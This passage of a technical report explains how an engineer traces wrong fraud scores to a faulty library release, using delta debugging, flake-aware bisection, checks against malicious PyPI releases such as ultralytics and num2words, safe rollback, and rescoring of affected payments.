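L is number 7 of the 16 packages and the time-zone package is number 12, so neither half produces the fault alone. The software then splits the packages into quarters and rules out 1 to 4, then 13 to 16. It continues with smaller groups until only 7 and 12 remain. The search takes 22 tests, or 10 if the software skips any set contained in a larger set that has already given the right count.

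For n changes, the method takes about log₂ n tests at best and n² + 3n at worst. For 16 packages, that is between 4 and 304 tests, compared with 65,536 possible combinations. The final set may not be the smallest possible, because the method checks only that no single change can be removed from it.

*Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) lists three assumptions behind delta debugging: adding changes never hides the fault, two separate sets of changes do not each cause it, and every combination gives a clear result. Package upgrades often break the last assumption, because L 2.4.8 may not run with an old version of another package.

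Cleve and Zeller had this problem with the GNU debugger, a program for finding faults in other programs. They divided an update of 178,000 lines into 8,721 edits, but almost no combination of edits produced a working program. Their software needed 470 tests to find the edit that caused the fault, but only 97 after they grouped edits to the same function. An engineer can likewise group packages that depend on each other and always upgrade them together.

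JAX's *Investigating a regression* recommends an even simpler way to avoid incompatible versions, which is to test each night's ready-made container, in which the versions already work together. The developers did this to find the cause of a 15% slowdown. The issuer could test its own past environments in the same way, but if several packages changed in a single rebuild, this would not show which one caused the fault.

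### Noisy tests and Google's experience

A single misleading result can send a bisection in the wrong direction. In *Flake Aware Culprit Finding*, Henderson, Dorward and colleagues (2023) studied this problem at Google, where automated tests sometimes fail even though the code is fine. About 40% of the 13,600 test failures they examined were not caused by any code change, but an ordinary bisection can still identify one as the cause.

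Their method assigns a probability to each change being responsible, and to none being responsible. Suppose there are four changes, all five possibilities are equally likely, and the test fails by chance 10% of the time. If the test fails after the second change, the probability rises from 20% to about 43% for each of the first two changes and falls to about 4% for each of the other three possibilities. Ordinary bisection would have ruled out those three. The software keeps testing and updating the probabilities until one explanation is convincing.

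When a code change was responsible, the method identified it in about 97.5% of cases, and ordinary bisection did nearly as well, at 96.1%. The new method's advantage was much larger when no change was responsible. The comparison may favour the new method somewhat, because Google had used a version of it to collect the cases.

An intermittent fault in a fraud feature can still produce a correct count by luck, so only a wrong count is reliable evidence. Henderson and colleagues make the opposite assumption about tests at Google, treating a pass as reliable and a failure as a possible false alarm. Suppose the fault in L appears in only three of every four runs. Three of the seven tests in the example include the faulty code, so if the engineer runs each test once, the chance that all three show the fault is 42%. If the engineer runs each test five times, the chance that all three show it at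 least once rises to 99.7%.

Google also checks a sample of its results automatically. A change was wrongly blamed if the test ever passes with it, or never passes on the version just before it. The software alternates between the two versions so that a change on the test machine is less likely to look like a change in the code. If it cannot reproduce the result 17 hours later, the failure may depend on the time or on something outside the code.

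All these systems need a failing test to start from, and a silent score shift does not produce one. Before the search can begin, someone has to do the harder work of noticing the wrong feature and writing a test for it, such as a check that payment 5507312 has a count of five.

### Malicious releases between clean ones

Bisection also assumes that once a fault appears, it stays in every later release, but in the attack on ultralytics it did not. Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 were malicious, the security company ReversingLabs found that 8.3.43 was clean, and versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 were malicious again.

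Suppose an engineer knows that 8.3.40 is clean and 8.3.46 is not, and bisects the releases between them. Version 8.3.43 passes the test, so the engineer looks only at later releases and concludes that the problem began with 8.3.45. If the company was running 8.3.42 when the scores changed, that conclusion is wrong, because the search skipped the release that changed them. The engineer should therefore test the exact artifact that ran, identified by its hash, before bisecting its neighbours. If there are only a few releases, it is safest to test them all.

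A correct result in a replay does not prove that a package is sound. The fixed date in Equifax's code would have produced correct features in a replay with the clock set to that date. Other code depends on the machine type or on data from an outside server that an isolated replay cannot reach. If the original system recorded a count of one and a replay with the same artifacts returns five, the engineer has not reproduced the fault and still has to explain the recorded value.

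The engineer can then restore the original conditions one at a time, replaying the payment with the copied disk, on the same type of machine, and with saved responses from outside services. If the count changes when only the clock changes, the fault depends on time, and the engineer can look for the code that reads the date.

### Telling a compromise from a mistake

The tests so far show that L 2.4.6 introduced the fault, but not whether anyone intended it. To find out how the faulty code got into the release, the engineer compares the published artifact with the public source code for that version.

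Google's *OSS Rebuild* automatically rebuilds popular packages on PyPI and two other registries from their source. According to Google, it compares each result with the published file, ignoring harmless differences such as file compression. For less popular packages, the engineer has to do the rebuild. Solarin and colleagues found that rebuilds often fail to match for reasons other than tampering, but the engineer already knows what to look for, so only the code that counts payments needs to match.

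A replay can show whether the error is in the source code or was introduced later, even when the files are hard to compare. The engineer builds L 2.4.6 from its public source and uses it in place of the published artifact. If the rebuilt version also returns a count of one, the error is in the source code. If it returns five, the error was introduced between the source code and the registry. Tampering or a faulty build tool could be the cause, so the engineer should repeat the build with the tool versions the maintainers used.

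This comparison would have revealed the tampering in the ultralytics attack. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024) reports that the malicious code was in the PyPI files but not in the public repository.

How a release was published can provide further evidence. In July 2025, for example, the owner of num2words, a Python package that turns numbers into words, entered his login details on pypj.org, a website that imitated PyPI. The attacker used his account to create a new access token and upload two malicious versions, 0.5.15 and 0.5.16.

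The security company StepSecurity pointed out that version 0.5.15, unlike earlier releases, had no matching tag, the label that marks a release in the source code. There were no related code changes either. Someone raised the alarm about two hours after the release, but automatic update tools had already proposed the new version to many projects.

A missing tag alone would be weak evidence, because maintainers sometimes forget to add one. The case became clear when the owner confirmed the phishing attack and found a token he did not recognise. PyPI also linked the account to the attacker's server. The account matters as much as the file, because after announcing the removal of 0.5.15 at 16:38 UTC on 28 July, the owner also had to remove 0.5.16 and the token, which he announced 16 minutes later. OSV's *GHSA-jxr6-qrxx-2ph2* (2025) lists both versions as affected.

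The engineer should ask L's maintainers whether they published 2.4.6 and why they changed the counting code, preferably through a channel that does not depend on the publishing account. If the change is in the public source code, a regular contributor wrote it, and the release notes describe an attempt to speed up time-zone handling, an honest mistake is by far the most likely explanation. A hostile maintainer could leave the same evidence, but without some sign of that, the engineer should report only that L 2.4.6 and later versions undercount certain payments, and not accuse the maintainers of an attack that the tests have not shown.

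### Rolling back safely

The issuer can now stop the wrong scores by returning to an earlier version of L. *SafeRevert*, a Google study of 25,137 changes that had broken software, examined when a computer has enough evidence to undo a change automatically. Its method recommended twice as many of the harmful changes for removal as a simpler method did, while meeting Google's safety requirement. A fraud team makes such decisions far less often, so a person can check each one.

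Cash App's *Reverting Commits in Client Apps* warns that rolling back code can be dangerous if nobody understands why it fixes the problem. Version 2.4.0 might, for instance, lack an important security fix or fail to read running totals that 2.4.8 has saved in a new format. The issuer could instead use 2.4.5, which is newer and counted correctly in the bisection. It should still compare the features from 2.4.5 with those from 2.4.0, since the model was trained on the older version.

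The newest release is not necessarily safer. The maintainers of ultralytics published 8.3.42 to replace the malicious 8.3.41, but it contained the same malicious code. Before adopting L 2.4.9, the issuer should replay the same 80 payments with it and check that every count is correct.

### Recomputing features and scores

Once the library is correct, the issuer has to recompute every stored feature and running total that 2.4.8 touched. It should then rescore every payment that the faulty environment scored, about 21 million from 9 to 30 June. At 200 milliseconds per payment, this would take one machine 49 days, or 50 machines about a day. Rescoring only the 105,000 payments with unusual time-zone offsets would take one machine six hours and is a sensible place to start, but it would miss any affected payments outside that group. The issuer should select payments by environment hash rather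 than date, because some machines may have received the new version later than others.

Rescoring the original raw inputs with L 2.4.0 and the model in service at the time shows which decisions would have been different. In the example, these include about 504 missed frauds and some genuine payments that the correct score would have flagged. Investigators should first check cards that are still active, because a thief may still be using them.

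Adding up only the payments whose decisions changed can understate the loss. Suppose the correct score would have led the issuer to block a card after its fifth payment, and the thief used the card again three days later. That last payment gets a low score with either version, so its decision does not change, but it would not have gone through if the issuer had blocked the card. To count such losses, the issuer has to follow each card from its first changed decision onwards.

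### Correcting labels, models and decisions

Some of the missed payments may be labelled "genuine" although they were fraudulent. The issuer can mark these payments as unknown, leave them out of training and have investigators check as many as possible. It should not simply change the labels to "fraud", because a high corrected score does not prove fraud.

If the issuer retrained its fraud model on 25 June, it should use the previous model with the old library until it has trained a replacement on recomputed features and corrected labels. Other models, such as one that checks customer logins, may use the same count. The environment hash stored with each feature value makes those models easier to find.

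The issuer should tell cardholders whose accounts were affected, refund them where necessary and inform regulators if the law requires it. If it suspects a compromise, it should also alert the registry. The maintainers need a small example they can run, such as the two payments made ten minutes apart at UTC+5:45, which version 2.4.5 counts as two and version 2.4.6 counts as one. The example also belongs in the issuer's known-answer tests, with two as the correct answer.
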